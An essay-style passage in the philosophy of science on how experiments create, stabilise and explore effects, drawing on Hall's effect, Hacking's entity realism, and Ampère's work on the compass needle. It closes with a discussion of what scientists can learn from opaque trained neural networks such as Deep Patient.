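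Hall considered what else could have moved the needle. The deflection was too large to come from the magnet acting directly on the needle. It also lasted, whereas induction produces only a brief current when a magnet switches on or off. And it reversed when he reversed the magnet. Other physicists later suggested that the magnet was straining the metal, and that the strain produced heat and therefore a voltage. To test this, Hall fixed two similar steel strips to glass in different ways so that the strains would differ. He found that strain made no significant difference.

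On 12 November Hall took some rough measurements. The table below gives the currents in his units, with the galvanometer current in billionths, and the magnetic field in multiples of the horizontal component of the earth's field.

| Current through gold | Magnetic field | Current through galvanometer | Gold current × field ÷ galvanometer current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0616 | 11,420 | 2.32 | 303 |
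| 0.0249 | 11,240 | 0.85 | 329 |
| 0.0389 | 11,060 | 1.35 | 319 |
| 0.0598 | 7,670 | 1.47 | 312 |
| 0.0595 | 5,700 | 1.04 | 326 |

The current multiplied by the field is two and a half times as large in the first row as in the second, but the numbers in the last column differ by at most about 8 per cent. Hall concluded that, for a given apparatus, the effect is proportional to the current times the field. When he replaced the gold leaf with a copper strip a quarter of a millimetre thick, he could no longer detect the effect.

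The modern explanation, which Leadstone outlines, accounts for this failure and for Rowland's. A charge e moving at speed v across a magnetic field B feels a sideways force evB. Charge therefore builds up along one edge of the strip, until the resulting voltage V across the width b pushes back with an equal force, eV/b. This gives V = vBb. If the strip has thickness t and contains n moving charges per unit of volume, the current I is nevbt, and so

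V = IB/(net)

The voltage depends on the strip's thickness but not its width. The copper strip was about 2,500 times thicker than gold leaf, which is about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, so the same current would have produced a voltage thousands of times smaller. Rowland had used plates of copper and brass.

Hall thus got his question from Maxwell's book and had a hypothesis of his own to test, so he did not find the effect by chance. But Maxwell had predicted that there would be no effect, and Gustav Wiedemann's standard textbook of 1872 described a similar arrangement as a demonstration that there was none. Hall and Rowland did expect an effect, but they thought the sideways voltage would point the same way as the ordinary force on a wire, and in gold and silver it pointed the other way. Hall's case is therefore weak evidence that experiment comes before theory, but much better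 evidence that someone can establish an effect without being able to explain it.

The later history supports Hacking's claim that effects outlast theories. Rowland proposed that a magnetic field rotates the direction of the current, much as it rotates the polarisation of light passing through some materials. The analogy led him to expect the effect in iron to have the opposite sign to that in gold, and Hall found that it did. But when they then tried nickel, which is also strongly magnetic, it had the same sign as gold. Hall kept measuring, and in 1881 he reported a value of −8.6 for silver. The modern value is −8.4, if Leadstone is right that the units differ only by a power of ten.

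After physicists identified the electron in 1897, the formula above could explain the voltage in silver but not in zinc, where the voltage has the sign that positive moving charges would produce. Quantum theory explained the sign in zinc around 1930. By then physicists had long abandoned the idea that electricity is an incompressible fluid, which had helped Hall decide what to measure, but a strip of gold leaf in a magnetic field still gave the same voltage.

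### Creating an effect or isolating it

In *The creation of phenomena*, a chapter of his 1983 book, Hacking wrote that scientists discover phenomena in nature, but also that "often they create the phenomena which then become the centrepieces of theory". *Experimental effects and causal representations* (Keyser 2017) explains that Hacking often preferred the word "effect" for regularities that people produce by intervening. He thought that nature by itself offers observers few regularities, apart from such things as the movements of the planets and stars. He later traced this kind of laboratory work to the seventeenth century and Robert Boyle's air pump, which produced a vacuum, according to *Leviathan and the Air Pump* (Martínez 2025).

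One could object that Hall created only an arrangement of gold, glass and wire, since magnetic fields pushed on moving charges long before his 1879 experiment. They also do so in the upper atmosphere, where geophysicists call the resulting currents "Hall currents". Bogen and Woodward denied that physicists create most of the phenomena they study, and would say that a good experiment removes whatever was hiding an effect.

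Hacking's claim that experimenters "create" phenomena was more modest than it sounds. In a 1990 review of Peter Galison's *How Experiments End*, he credited Maxwell with showing how experimenters create phenomena by shielding their apparatus from "disturbing agents". These phenomena do not occur until people have isolated them from the ordinary course of events. Hacking later said, in a remark quoted in *Did Hacking Convert?*, that he had never thought of electrons as created, but had thought of the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of a metal) as created "in a pure state".

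A "nomological machine", in Nancy Cartwright's sense, is an arrangement of parts with stable capacities that, in a suitable and stable environment, behaves regularly enough for people to describe it with a law. The tendency of a magnetic field to push moving charges sideways existed before Hall. A steady voltage proportional to the current times the field also requires a thin strip, a constant current and two contacts opposite each other, which people have to put together. It seems fair to say that Hall isolated the tendency and created the regularity. The case for "create" is stronger for Bose–Einstein condensates in dilute gases. Experimenters make them at less than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, while even empty space is about 2.7 degrees above it.

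What experimenters can conclude about the world outside the laboratory depends on whether they have isolated a general tendency or produced an effect that needs the whole experimental arrangement. They can expect to find a general tendency elsewhere, combined with others, but an effect that needs the whole arrangement may be informative only about that arrangement. They cannot determine which they have from the apparatus alone, however reliable it is. Experiments therefore face a problem similar to what Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to its target.

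### Making an effect reliable

Stabilising an effect means making it occur reliably under stated conditions, so that others can reproduce it. The American philosopher and physicist Charles Sanders Peirce said that an experimenter who speaks of a phenomenon, such as Hall's effect, means what will happen to anybody who fulfils certain conditions, not an event that once happened to somebody. Hacking added that scientists seldom repeat an experiment exactly, and instead improve it until the effect appears regularly.

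Producing a phenomenon sometimes takes longer than finding the theory of it. Einstein's prediction did not explain how to cool a gas enough to make a condensate, and physicists took seventy years to work that out. Two American groups succeeded in 1995, and about 30 teams had made condensates by 2002. In 2005 two laboratories in Toronto succeeded within six weeks of each other. Hacking reported that setting up a laboratory still took two years or more but was becoming routine.

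Rowland's attempt shows why it can be hard to say who first established an effect. In 1879 Hall described it as a failure, but fifteen years later, according to Leadstone, Rowland wrote that he had obtained the effect "on a small scale" before Hall tried. Rowland may have seen the needle move, but he had not found the conditions under which it would move whenever he wanted, which gold leaf later made possible.

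### Using electrons to investigate something else

Hacking also concluded that we may believe in an unobservable thing when we can reliably use it to produce effects elsewhere, a view called *entity realism*. A physicist who holds this view can believe in electrons without believing any complete theory of them.

Hacking traced his own conviction to a conversation with a friend about an experiment at Stanford. Physicists there were looking for free quarks, particles whose charge is a fraction of an electron's. They used a small ball of superconducting niobium, whose charge would never leak away. They changed the charge gradually to see whether it passed from negative to positive at zero or at a third of an electron's charge. The second result would mean that a free quark was on the ball. When Hacking asked how they changed the charge, his friend said that they sprayed the ball with positrons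 to increase it or with electrons to decrease it. Hacking concluded, "If you can spray them then they are real".

The slogan is memorable but misleading, because it suggests that affecting electrons is enough. The physicists were spraying electrons in order to find out about quarks. Hacking's main example makes this clearer. In 1978 physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center wanted to know whether the weak force, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactivity, acts differently on left-handed and right-handed electrons. (An electron's handedness depends on whether its spin points along its direction of travel or against it.)

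The experimenters shone polarised laser light on a crystal of gallium arsenide, which then gave off more electrons of one handedness than of the other. Reversing the polarisation reversed the handedness of most of the electrons. They did this at random from one pulse to the next, so that they would not mistake a slow drift in the equipment for a result. Then they accelerated the electrons, fired them into deuterium and counted how many scattered. The counts for the two kinds of electron differed by about one part in ten thousand. Physicists learned from this difference that the weak force breaks mirror symmetry even in interactions where the electron keeps its charge.

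These people designed and repaired the equipment using what Hacking called "home truths", a modest number of facts about an electron's mass, charge and spin. They were not testing whether electrons exist, because the designers had assumed that they do before the experiment began. Hacking therefore insisted that he was not inferring the reality of electrons from the experiment's success.

It is less clear what Hacking's argument is. In *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, Miller offers five readings. On one, so much control over electrons would be a miracle if electrons did not exist. This argument infers existence from success, so it will not persuade anyone who already distrusts such inferences. On another, experimenters cannot avoid treating electrons as real, so they are rationally bound to believe in them. Miller points out that practising religious people may be bound to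 believe in God in the same way, and that it does not follow that everyone else must believe too. Hilary Putnam, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, suspected that Hacking had no argument, only an observation about what convinces us. He compared Hacking to Samuel Johnson, who kicked a stone to refute the philosopher George Berkeley and thereby assumed what he was supposed to prove.

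These objections miss something in Hacking's position. A mistaken belief about a tool tends to cause trouble when people build more tools that depend on it, while a mistaken belief that only explains past results may never cause any. But successful use doesn't show that the user's theory of the tool is true. In *Five Theses on Instrumental Realism*, Baird (1988) imagines that computer diskettes store information radioactively, and that IBM has told everyone they work magnetically so as not to alarm customers. People still save and retrieve their files, and they are right that something on the diskette stores them, even though they are wrong about what it is. Baird wants to tie realism to what people do with instruments and separate it from theories about the things they manipulate.

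Successfully using something therefore supports only the description that the use depends on. A person can save a file without any view about magnetism, but the Stanford physicists could not have designed their electron source without some beliefs about spin. Those beliefs are causal claims, even if they fall far short of a full theory of electrons, so critics are right that manipulation requires some causal theory. Hacking in effect accepts this, because what he calls "home truths" are causal claims of this kind.

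Critics also disagree with Hacking about which entities qualify as real. By Miller's account, entity realism includes electrons, protons and photons but leaves out neutrinos, the bosons that carry the weak force, and black holes. Neutrinos are a strange omission, since physicists in the 1970s were already firing beams of them at atomic nuclei to study quarks. Dudley Shapere objected in 1993 that Hacking tended to confuse things we cannot interfere with and things we cannot use. For example, astronomers cannot move a cluster of galaxies, but they use its gravity as a lens to observe galaxies behind it.

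Other cases suggest that the criterion is too generous. The positive voltage in zinc comes from what physicists call holes, which are places where an electron is missing and which behave like positive charges. Engineers control holes in transistors and use them to do all sorts of things. By Hacking's criterion, holes seem to be as real as electrons. A defender could accept this, or could reply that the engineers are really moving electrons about. The second answer may well be right, but it relies on a theory of what holes are. (Researchers who alter features inside a neural network face a similar doubt about what they are altering.)

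### How theory helps to stabilise effects

Hacking later gave theory a larger part. In a 1992 paper, *The Self-Vindication of the Laboratory Sciences*, he asked why so much laboratory knowledge lasts. Jacqueline Sullivan (2021) gives a full account of his answer in *Understanding stability in cognitive neuroscience through Hacking's lens*. Hacking listed 15 elements of an experiment and sorted them into ideas, things and marks. A laboratory science becomes stable, on his account, as scientists adjust all of these to one another. Hall's experiment fits the scheme well:

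| | What it includes | What Hall changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Questions, background knowledge, theories, hypotheses, understanding of the apparatus | From a current that moves sideways to one that only presses sideways |
| Things | The object under study, instruments that alter it, detectors, other tools | From a spiral of wire to a strip of gold leaf |
| Marks | Data, and ways of processing and interpreting them | From readings of resistance to readings of sideways voltage |

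Hacking presented this as an extension of Pierre Duhem's point that when a theory conflicts with an observation, scientists can keep the theory and change some other assumption, such as one about how an instrument works. Hacking added that they can also rebuild the instrument or process the data differently. Over time, they come to test their theories with apparatus that has developed alongside those theories. Hacking called a science in this condition "self-vindicating".

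The idea that scientists adjust theory, among other things, to make an effect stable is hard to reconcile with the 1983 book, in which effects persist whatever happens to theories. If adjusting theory helps make an effect stable, the effect presumably depends on theory at least partly. Hall's notebooks are evidence against a second worry, that scientists who may change the theory, the equipment and the analysis until they agree could reach agreement whatever the world is like. Hall took 520 readings without finding the increase he wanted, and nickel did not fit Rowland's analogy. Scientists can adjust many things in a laboratory, but they cannot count on any particular adjustment to work.

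Galison (1988), commenting in *Philosophy in the Laboratory* on an earlier version of Hacking's argument, thought that stability had to come from more than agreement between theory and experiment. Physicists have separate traditions of theory, experiment and instrument-making, and these do not all break at the same time. His example was the discovery in 1986 of ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than accepted theory allowed. Experimenters had to give up some theoretical expectations, but they did not need a new way to measure resistance.

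Part of Hacking's original claim survives. Experimenters can establish an effect with no theory of why it occurs, or with a false one, and can keep the effect when the theory changes. But they do need some ideas. Hall needed to understand his galvanometer, and the idea of an incompressible fluid helped him even though it was wrong. Even this narrower independence needs more explanation than Hacking gave it. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks how experiment "manages to get a life of its own" and thinks that philosophers, decades after Hacking, still have to build a full account of experiment.

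Hacking's claim to have started such an account is disputed. In *Philosophers of Experiment*, Hacking (1989) wrote that a decade earlier there had been "almost no reflective philosophy of experiment". Simons and Vagelli (2021) show in *Were experiments ever neglected?* that this is wrong, and list Ernst Mach, Duhem, John Dewey and several others who had written about experiment. In a 1928 book on experiment, Hugo Dingler also said that he knew of no earlier philosophy of it. By 2006 Hacking was describing his own book as only one early contribution among many.

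The most interesting of these predecessors is Gaston Bachelard, who wrote in 1931 that modern scientists construct new phenomena rather than simply find them. His examples included the separate paths that isotopes of an element follow in a mass spectroscope, which do not occur in nature. Hacking acknowledged that his and Bachelard's positions were "strikingly similar". But Bachelard called these paths "reified theorems", meaning theory turned into a physical thing. The view that scientists create phenomena therefore does not imply the view that they do so independently of theory. Hacking held both views in 1983, but by 1992 he had moved some way towards Bachelard.

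### When stability is harder to obtain

Hall could compare his results by dividing one number by another. Jacqueline Sullivan applies Hacking's scheme to the study of thinking and memory in rodents, where results are much harder to compare. Researchers alter the activity of particular brain cells in a mouse or rat and observe how well it then performs a task. They hope to combine results from many laboratories into an explanation of how brains produce abilities such as memory and attention.

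One ability researchers study is pattern separation, keeping similar memories apart. People use it to remember where they parked today rather than yesterday. In one test for mice, the researcher places three objects in a round arena, two of them 50 degrees apart and the third at an equal distance from both, and lets the mouse explore. A day later, the mouse finds two objects, one where an object stood before and the other midway between the two original nearby positions. The objects are new copies, so the mouse cannot recognise them by smell. Mice prefer novelty, so a mouse that spends more time on the object in the new place presumably remembers that nothing stood there before.

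Problems could arise with each of Hacking's three kinds of element. Laboratories use different mazes, chambers and tasks, sometimes to study what they describe as the same ability. They make background assumptions, for instance about when to feed a rat that will perform only if it is hungry. They also have to decide what a preference for one object is evidence of, and Sullivan argues that the concepts for these abilities are not yet stable. If two laboratories use the phrase "pattern separation" for performance on different tasks, combining their results may not explain any particular phenomenon.

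Such a laboratory may well have found a reliable effect, for example that its mice nearly always prefer the object that has moved. Testing more mice on the same task will not show whether this effect is a phenomenon of memory. Hall did not face this difficulty, because he could report a sideways voltage without deciding what electricity was.

Hacking offered his scheme as a description of sciences that had already settled down, not as advice, and said that research at the frontier "can be as unstable as you please". Sullivan uses it to work out what an unsettled science lacks. She describes two collaborations that researchers have started to make their field more stable. Using the same equipment and tasks in many laboratories should make it easier to tell whether an effect depends on local conditions. It would not by itself show that a task measures the ability it is named after, since researchers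 could also standardise a poor test.

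## What do exploratory experiments do that tests of a theory do not?

Researchers cannot test a hypothesis about "pattern separation" until they agree on what the phrase covers. Scientists in other fields have faced the same difficulty. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, used the term *exploratory experimentation* for the work scientists do when they have no theory of what they are studying, and perhaps not even suitable concepts. He took his examples from the early history of electromagnetism. Richard Burian (1997) used the same term for Jean Brachet's research on nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) between 1938 and 1952.

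Steinle contrasted exploratory experiments with theory-driven ones, in which a theory sets the question and experimenters know roughly what results to expect. Not all theory-driven experiments are tests. Karaca (2016) points out in *A case study in experimental exploration* that measuring a constant that appears in a theory is also theory-driven in Steinle's sense. People usually design the apparatus for a theory-driven experiment around a single effect, while exploratory experiments need apparatus that allows many variations and can give unexpected results.

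Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, summarises Steinle's account. With one step added from Steinle's own description, the second below, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Vary many conditions of the experiment systematically.
2. Find out which conditions are indispensable to the effect and which only modify it.
3. Look for stable rules, often of the form "if this, then that".
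4. If existing concepts cannot express the rules, revise them or form new ones.
5. Build an arrangement that has only the indispensable conditions, so that the rule is easy to see.

### Ampère and the compass needle

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that electricity could move a magnet. He connected the ends of a battery with a wire, held the wire above and parallel to a compass needle, and saw the needle turn. Physicists were used to forces that pull or push objects along the line between them, but this needle turned across the wire. Putting a metal disc between the wire and the needle made no difference, though it would have blocked an ordinary electric attraction.

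Other researchers could reproduce the effect but had trouble describing it. In *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), Steinle reports that they often needed half a page to describe a battery, a wire and a needle. They used compass points to give the position of each, and sometimes of the experimenter too. Each description applied to only one experiment.

Their idea of a battery also hindered them. Most physicists thought of it as a Leyden jar (a glass jar that stores electric charge and releases it in a spark) that somehow kept recharging itself. They believed that it acted through the charges at its two ends, and they treated the wire as separate. *The key role of Oersted's and Ampère's 1820 electromagnetic experiments* (Blondel and Benseghir, 2017) describes an experiment that this idea led to. At the request of the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, a physicist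 named Boisgiraud tested whether wires that ended in sharp points and did not touch affected a needle. He found no effect.

André-Marie Ampère, a professor of mathematics in Paris with no easy access to a laboratory, took up the problem in September. He varied the strength of the battery and swapped its ends. He also changed the length and material of the needle, and put it above, below and on either side of the wire.

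One complication was that the earth's magnetism pulls a needle back towards the north. In modern terms, if the wire's magnetic field is B and the horizontal part of the earth's field is H, at right angles to it, the needle settles at an angle φ from north, where

tan φ = B/H

When the wire's magnetic force, B, is half the earth's, H, the needle turns by 27 degrees. When they are equal it turns by 45 degrees, and when B is twice H it turns by 63. Anyone who only wrote down angles would therefore get a different result for each battery and each distance from the wire. Ampère mounted a needle so that it could turn only in a plane at right angles to the earth's magnetic force, which kept that force from affecting its direction. This "astatic" needle set itself at right angles to the wire, whether the battery was strong or weak. The effect required a closed circuit, while the earth's magnetism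 only modified it.

He also needed a rule for which way the needle turns. For a wire that runs north and south, there are four cases:

| Direction of current in the wire | Position of the wire | North end of the needle turns |
|---|---|---|
| Northward | Above the needle | West |
| Northward | Below the needle | East |
| Southward | Above the needle | East |
| Southward | Below the needle | West |

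Ampère replaced such lists with a single rule. If a person lay along the wire facing the needle, with the current entering at the feet and leaving at the head, the north end of the needle would always turn to that person's left. The rule also covers vertical and east-west wires, which the table leaves out. It uses a new idea, the left and right of a current, and requires the current to have a direction.

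Ampère then put one compass on top of the battery and another on top of the wire. Suppose the battery's positive end points north, and the wire runs back beside the battery from the positive end to the negative end. The needle on the battery turns east and the needle on the wire turns west. The same rule gives both results if something flows round the whole circuit, southward through the wire and northward through the battery. The results are puzzling if the battery and the wire are separate things that each have a positive end in the north.

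This work produced the concept of electric current, a quantity that has only a direction and a strength and is the same in the battery and in the wire. Blondel and Benseghir consider the two-compass experiment crucial to this concept. In his *Memoir Presented to the Royal Academy of Sciences* of October 1820, Ampère distinguished current from tension, which appears when non-conducting material separates two electrified bodies. Physicists already had an instrument for tension, the electrometer, but it showed nothing once a wire joined the ends of the battery. Ampère proposed using a magnetic needle to detect current, and called the instrument a galvanometer.

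Ampère's rule for the needle works whether electricity is one fluid or two, so he did not have to decide what was flowing. Physicists still disagreed about this, and Fischer's *André-Marie Ampère, 200 years* traces the debate to the previous century. Ampère believed in two fluids and took the direction of the positive one as the direction of the current.

Steinle used manuscripts unknown to earlier historians to show that this exploratory phase lasted about three weeks. Ampère's later accounts of his work hide it. (It was not the only reason for his speed. Hofmann (2026), in *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, also mentions his philosophical views and his distance from the leading school of French physics.) Ampère went on to look for a law of the force between two short pieces of wire, of lengths ds and ds′, carrying currents i and i′ at a distance r apart:

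force = i ds × i′ ds′ × (sin α sin β cos γ − ½ cos α cos β) / r²

Here α and β are the angles that the two pieces make with the line between them, and γ is the angle between the planes that contain each piece and that line. If the pieces lie side by side with their currents in the same direction, α and β are 90 degrees and γ is 0. The expression in brackets then equals 1, and the pieces attract each other. If they lie end to end, all the angles are 0, the expression equals −½, and the pieces repel each other. Nobody could have written this formula before the concept of current existed, because i is a measure of current.

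Ampère based his final derivation on four experiments in which the forces cancel and a movable part of the circuit stays still. He designed each one to settle a single question, whereas in September 1820 he had been trying one position after another to see what the needle would do. By 1826 he also had a theory of magnetism, and according to Hofmann, Ampère burst into tears when an experiment did not give the result he had predicted from the theory. A revised version of the experiment later succeeded.

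### Checking one technique against another

In Burian's case, Brachet wanted to know where nucleic acids were in a cell and when they appeared there, but many of the techniques for finding them were new and nobody knew how far to trust them. He and his colleagues therefore used several techniques on the same material. For example, they stained cells with a dye that RNA takes up, then treated similar cells with an enzyme that breaks RNA down. If the colour disappeared after the treatment, the dye had probably been marking RNA.

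This let them locate the substances without first deciding what function the substances had. Steinle's explorers mainly change the conditions of an experiment, while Burian's mainly change the means of observing it. Explorers often need to do both, since a rule found by varying the conditions is of little use if it describes an artifact of the stain.

### How much theory explorers use

Exploratory experiments also depend on theory. Brachet relied on a good deal of chemistry, and Ampère knew how to build a circuit. Kenneth Waters argued that background theory can inform an exploratory experiment, but that experimenters do not use a theory of the phenomenon to limit the results they look for, as they do in a theory-driven experiment. His example was genetics between the 1920s and the 1940s. Geneticists used the theory of inheritance to work out which gene a mutation had changed and where it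 lay on a chromosome. They did this to learn about the process the mutation had disturbed, such as the growth of a wing, rather than to test the theory.

Elliott's example is research on whether very small particles are poisonous. Toxicologists had long found that the harm a substance does is roughly proportional to its mass. But for particles less than about 100 nanometres across, a smaller mass sometimes did as much harm or more. One possible reason is that smaller particles have more surface area for their mass. Grinding 1,000-nanometre particles into 20-nanometre ones makes their total surface area 50 times as large, so a tenth of the original mass has five times the original surface area. A group of experts therefore proposed in 2005 to vary or measure about 15 properties, including shape, charge and storage history, and to look for effects in many tissues. They did not know which properties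 would matter, or whether "dose" should still mean mass.

Elliott suggests describing exploratory experiments by their aim, the role of theory in them and the method of varying conditions. The three cases compare as follows:

| | Aim | Role of theory | Method of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampère's needle | Finding rules and forming concepts | Very small | One person changes parts of one set-up |
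| Brachet's cells | Locating and identifying substances | Background chemistry and biology | Several techniques for the same substance |
| Small particles | Finding which properties predict harm | The old dose rule as a starting point | Many particles and tissues, and instruments that measure thousands of genes at once |

In *Classifying exploratory experimentation*, Mättig (2022) objects that the three dimensions are not independent, because the aim largely determines what theory can contribute. He also objects that people who test theories use the same methods of variation. He prefers to classify by aim alone. Some explorers fill gaps where a general theory is available but nobody can derive the details from it, which is also the situation with trained neural networks. Others search where no one has looked before, and a third group studies a surprising discovery from every side, as Ampère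 did. Mättig says that in all three cases explorers have background theory but lack a theory of what they are studying.

Karaca thinks even this is too strict. His example is ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, where bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. ATLAS can store only about a thousand of these events each second, so physicists must decide in advance which kinds to keep, and they can never examine the rest. They choose using theories of the same particles they are looking for. Karaca still considers the procedure exploratory, because they keep a wide enough range of events to find things that no single theory predicts. On his account, a procedure is exploratory if it widens the range of possible results.

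That definition is too broad. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, point out that running the collider for longer would also qualify. But Karaca is right that an experiment can rely heavily on theory and still be exploratory. Whether it is exploratory depends on whether the theory allows for results that it does not predict.

### Whether exploration justifies anything

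Jutta Schickore, a historian and philosopher of science, complained in 2016 that this literature describes what scientists do without showing how it gives them knowledge. Followers of Karl Popper, who held that scientists learn by trying to refute their theories, could accept every detail about Ampère's needle and still say that exploring gave him ideas, and that only later tests gave anyone a reason to accept those ideas. Steinle has replied that scientists need a stable set of concepts before they can state a theory, and that it is important to know how they obtain one. Beauchemin and Staley agree, but think he has not explained what makes the resulting concepts trustworthy.

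Beauchemin and Staley compare two kinds of search at the Large Hadron Collider. In one, physicists look for a particular new particle that some theory predicts. In the other, they choose combinations of particles that their detector measures well, and look for any excess over what the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts. The two searches use almost identical procedures, including the simulations and statistics. Beauchemin and Staley conclude that an experiment's context and aims make it exploratory, rather than anything in the experiment taken by itself, and that they also affect how people should judge it. Physicists looking for a predicted particle can concentrate on avoiding a false discovery, but in an open search they worry more about missing a real one, so it matters how widely they search.

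This explains well how the two searches differ, but it may not satisfy a follower of Popper, because the open search is still a test of the Standard Model and statisticians have always had to balance false alarms against missed effects. Boisgiraud's failure is a better answer to Schickore. His experiment was a fair test, and he was right that unconnected wires do not move a needle. But the idea he tested came from thinking of the battery as a charged jar, and he would have had little reason to test it if he had had the concept of a current in a closed circuit. Exploration therefore affects what scientists can learn from tests, because it can change which hypotheses they can state.

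One drawback of open searches is that they turn up more results that are due to chance. If chance alone would produce a certain excess once in a thousand tries, someone who looks in 100 separate places has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one. In December 2015 the teams running ATLAS and another detector reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass of about 750 gigaelectronvolts, roughly 800 times the mass of a proton. The ATLAS team calculated that chance would produce so large an excess at that particular mass about once in 20,000 tries, but that the figure was about one in 50 when they allowed for all the other places where they could have found one. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain the excess, but it disappeared in 2016 when the detectors had collected several times as much data.

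### Exploratory and unregistered research

Many psychologists now preregister their studies, which means they publicly commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before seeing the data. They call the planned analysis confirmatory and any analysis they think of later exploratory. This protects readers from researchers who find a pattern by searching and then claim to have predicted it.

Feest and Devezer, in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, support openness about methods but object to this use of "exploratory". On their account, exploration requires varying conditions systematically while it is still unclear which concepts apply. Searching old data for anything that looks significant is not systematic, and the data come from an experiment designed for another purpose. If a memory experiment used only one kind of maze, reanalyzing its data will not show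 what happens in a different maze. They argue that exploratory research should have standards, just as an Arctic expedition needs a plan and supplies.

Preregistering a study does not determine whether it is exploratory. Researchers could preregister a plan to vary ten conditions without predicting any result, and they would still be exploring. They could also test a definite prediction without registering it. Preregistration matters a great deal for a statistical test because it provides evidence of what researchers decided beforehand.

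Exploration can also help people interpret failed replications. *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, by Devezer and colleagues, argues that most published experiments are not ready to be replicated, because researchers have neither developed a precise theory nor systematically explored the experimental conditions. If a second laboratory fails to get the effect, nobody can tell whether the effect is unreal or the laboratory left out something essential.

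Feest and Devezer also include exploratory modelling, in which researchers vary a model's assumptions as an experimenter varies conditions. They distinguish four uses of it, including working out what a finished theory implies, such as the period of a pendulum with a wide swing, and examining how an experiment's design affects the data it will produce. A third use is finding out what is possible under given assumptions, as Schelling did with his chequerboard.

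The fourth use is to make a vague idea precise. Someone who models the idea that memories fade has to decide whether people lose the same number of items each day or the same proportion. Starting from 100 items, a loss of 10 a day leaves none after ten days, but a loss of 10 per cent a day leaves about 35. The modeller learns that "fade" covered two different claims, and needs data about people to find out which is true.

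### From a regularity to a cause

Exploration alone can justify a regularity within the conditions that people have varied. Each new position of Ampère's needle was a chance for his rule to fail. Once someone has stated a rule, the next variation is also a small test of it, so exploring and testing often alternate. Outside those conditions, the rule is a guess. Toxicologists had good evidence for their rule about mass, but it failed when they tried it on much smaller particles.

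Exploration can show that a concept is good enough to state reliable rules, but another concept may work just as well. Like Ampère, Michael Faraday explored electromagnetism systematically, beginning in 1821. He came to think in terms of lines of force that fill the space around wires and magnets, while Ampère thought of forces that act directly between distant pieces of current. Steinle emphasises that the two men developed incompatible sets of concepts in response to the same discovery. Physicists were still arguing about the resulting theories in the second half of the nineteenth century, and repeating Ørsted's experiment could not have settled the dispute.

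Exploration can also identify a candidate cause. If an experimenter changes one condition while keeping the others fixed, and the effect reliably changes too, that condition makes a difference in that set-up. Brachet's early evidence about RNA was weaker because it was a correlation. He noticed that cells that make a lot of protein contain a lot of RNA, and suggested that RNA helps make protein, but the cells might have had more of both for some other reason. In the 1950s he treated living onion roots with an enzyme that breaks down RNA, and they made much less protein. This was stronger evidence that cells need RNA to make protein, though the enzyme might have damaged the roots in some other way.

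## Is the study of trained networks an experimental science?

Brachet found his correlation by looking at cells. Scientists can now train a neural network to find correlations in datasets too large for anyone to look through. People often confuse the question of whether scientists can use such a network to understand something else, such as a disease, with the question of how the network itself works.

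### Using a network to understand the world

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained a network called Deep Patient on the records of about 700,000 patients. It predicts which of 78 medical problems, from severe diabetes to schizophrenia, a patient will develop, and does so more accurately than competing methods. Joel Dudley, one of its makers, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, more than the network's opacity, limits what doctors can learn from it about disease. Link uncertainty is the same lack of outside evidence that kept Schelling's chequerboard from explaining any actual city.

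Sullivan begins with factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. One program might keep a running total as it multiplies, while another first works out the factorial of 6 and then multiplies by 7. A climate scientist whose software uses factorials doesn't need to know which method it uses. Sullivan accepts that this has a limit. Someone who knew only that Schelling's board starts mixed and ends up divided, and not why the pieces move, would learn nothing about segregation. But she thinks engineers know more than that about a trained network. They know how they trained and tested it, and they have rough methods for finding which parts of an input affect the output.

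Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have good evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so they can learn from the network's results, at least for white skin, which most of the training pictures showed. The second, Deep Patient, did badly at predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient had the test does little to help predict the disease. If so, the network was partly relying on doctors' decisions to order tests.

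The third network guessed from photographs on dating websites whether people identified as gay or straight. Given five photographs of each person, it picked out the gay member of a pair 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But the network also picked up grooming and how people posed, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from, and that opacity cannot be the reason, because the skin cancer network is just as opaque.

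Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that this comparison keeps opacity the same and varies only the link. It can therefore show that the link matters, but Sullivan also needs to show that opacity doesn't. They also reject the analogy with factorials. A one-line rule gives the factorial of any number, but nobody has such a rule for recognising handwritten digits. With 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, there are 2^784 possible pictures, or about 10^236. The standard collection has labels for 70,000. A network may classify nearly all of those correctly without anyone knowing what rule it follows for the rest. Räz and Beisbart conclude that scientists who want to explain something with a network need to know why its predictions succeed, since they may succeed for the wrong reasons.

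Medical researchers once trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because of how hospitals already treated those patients, so using the ratings to decide who needed treatment would have been dangerous. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, treats this as a problem with the link between the network and the phenomenon, because the data did not represent what the researchers wanted to know. That seems right, since nobody could learn how hospitals treat asthma from the network's weights. But someone first has to notice that the network lowers its estimate of the risk for patients with asthma, which they could do by giving it data on invented patients who differ only in whether they have asthma. So people do need to know something about the network,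 as Räz and Beisbart say, but perhaps not much about its internal workings.

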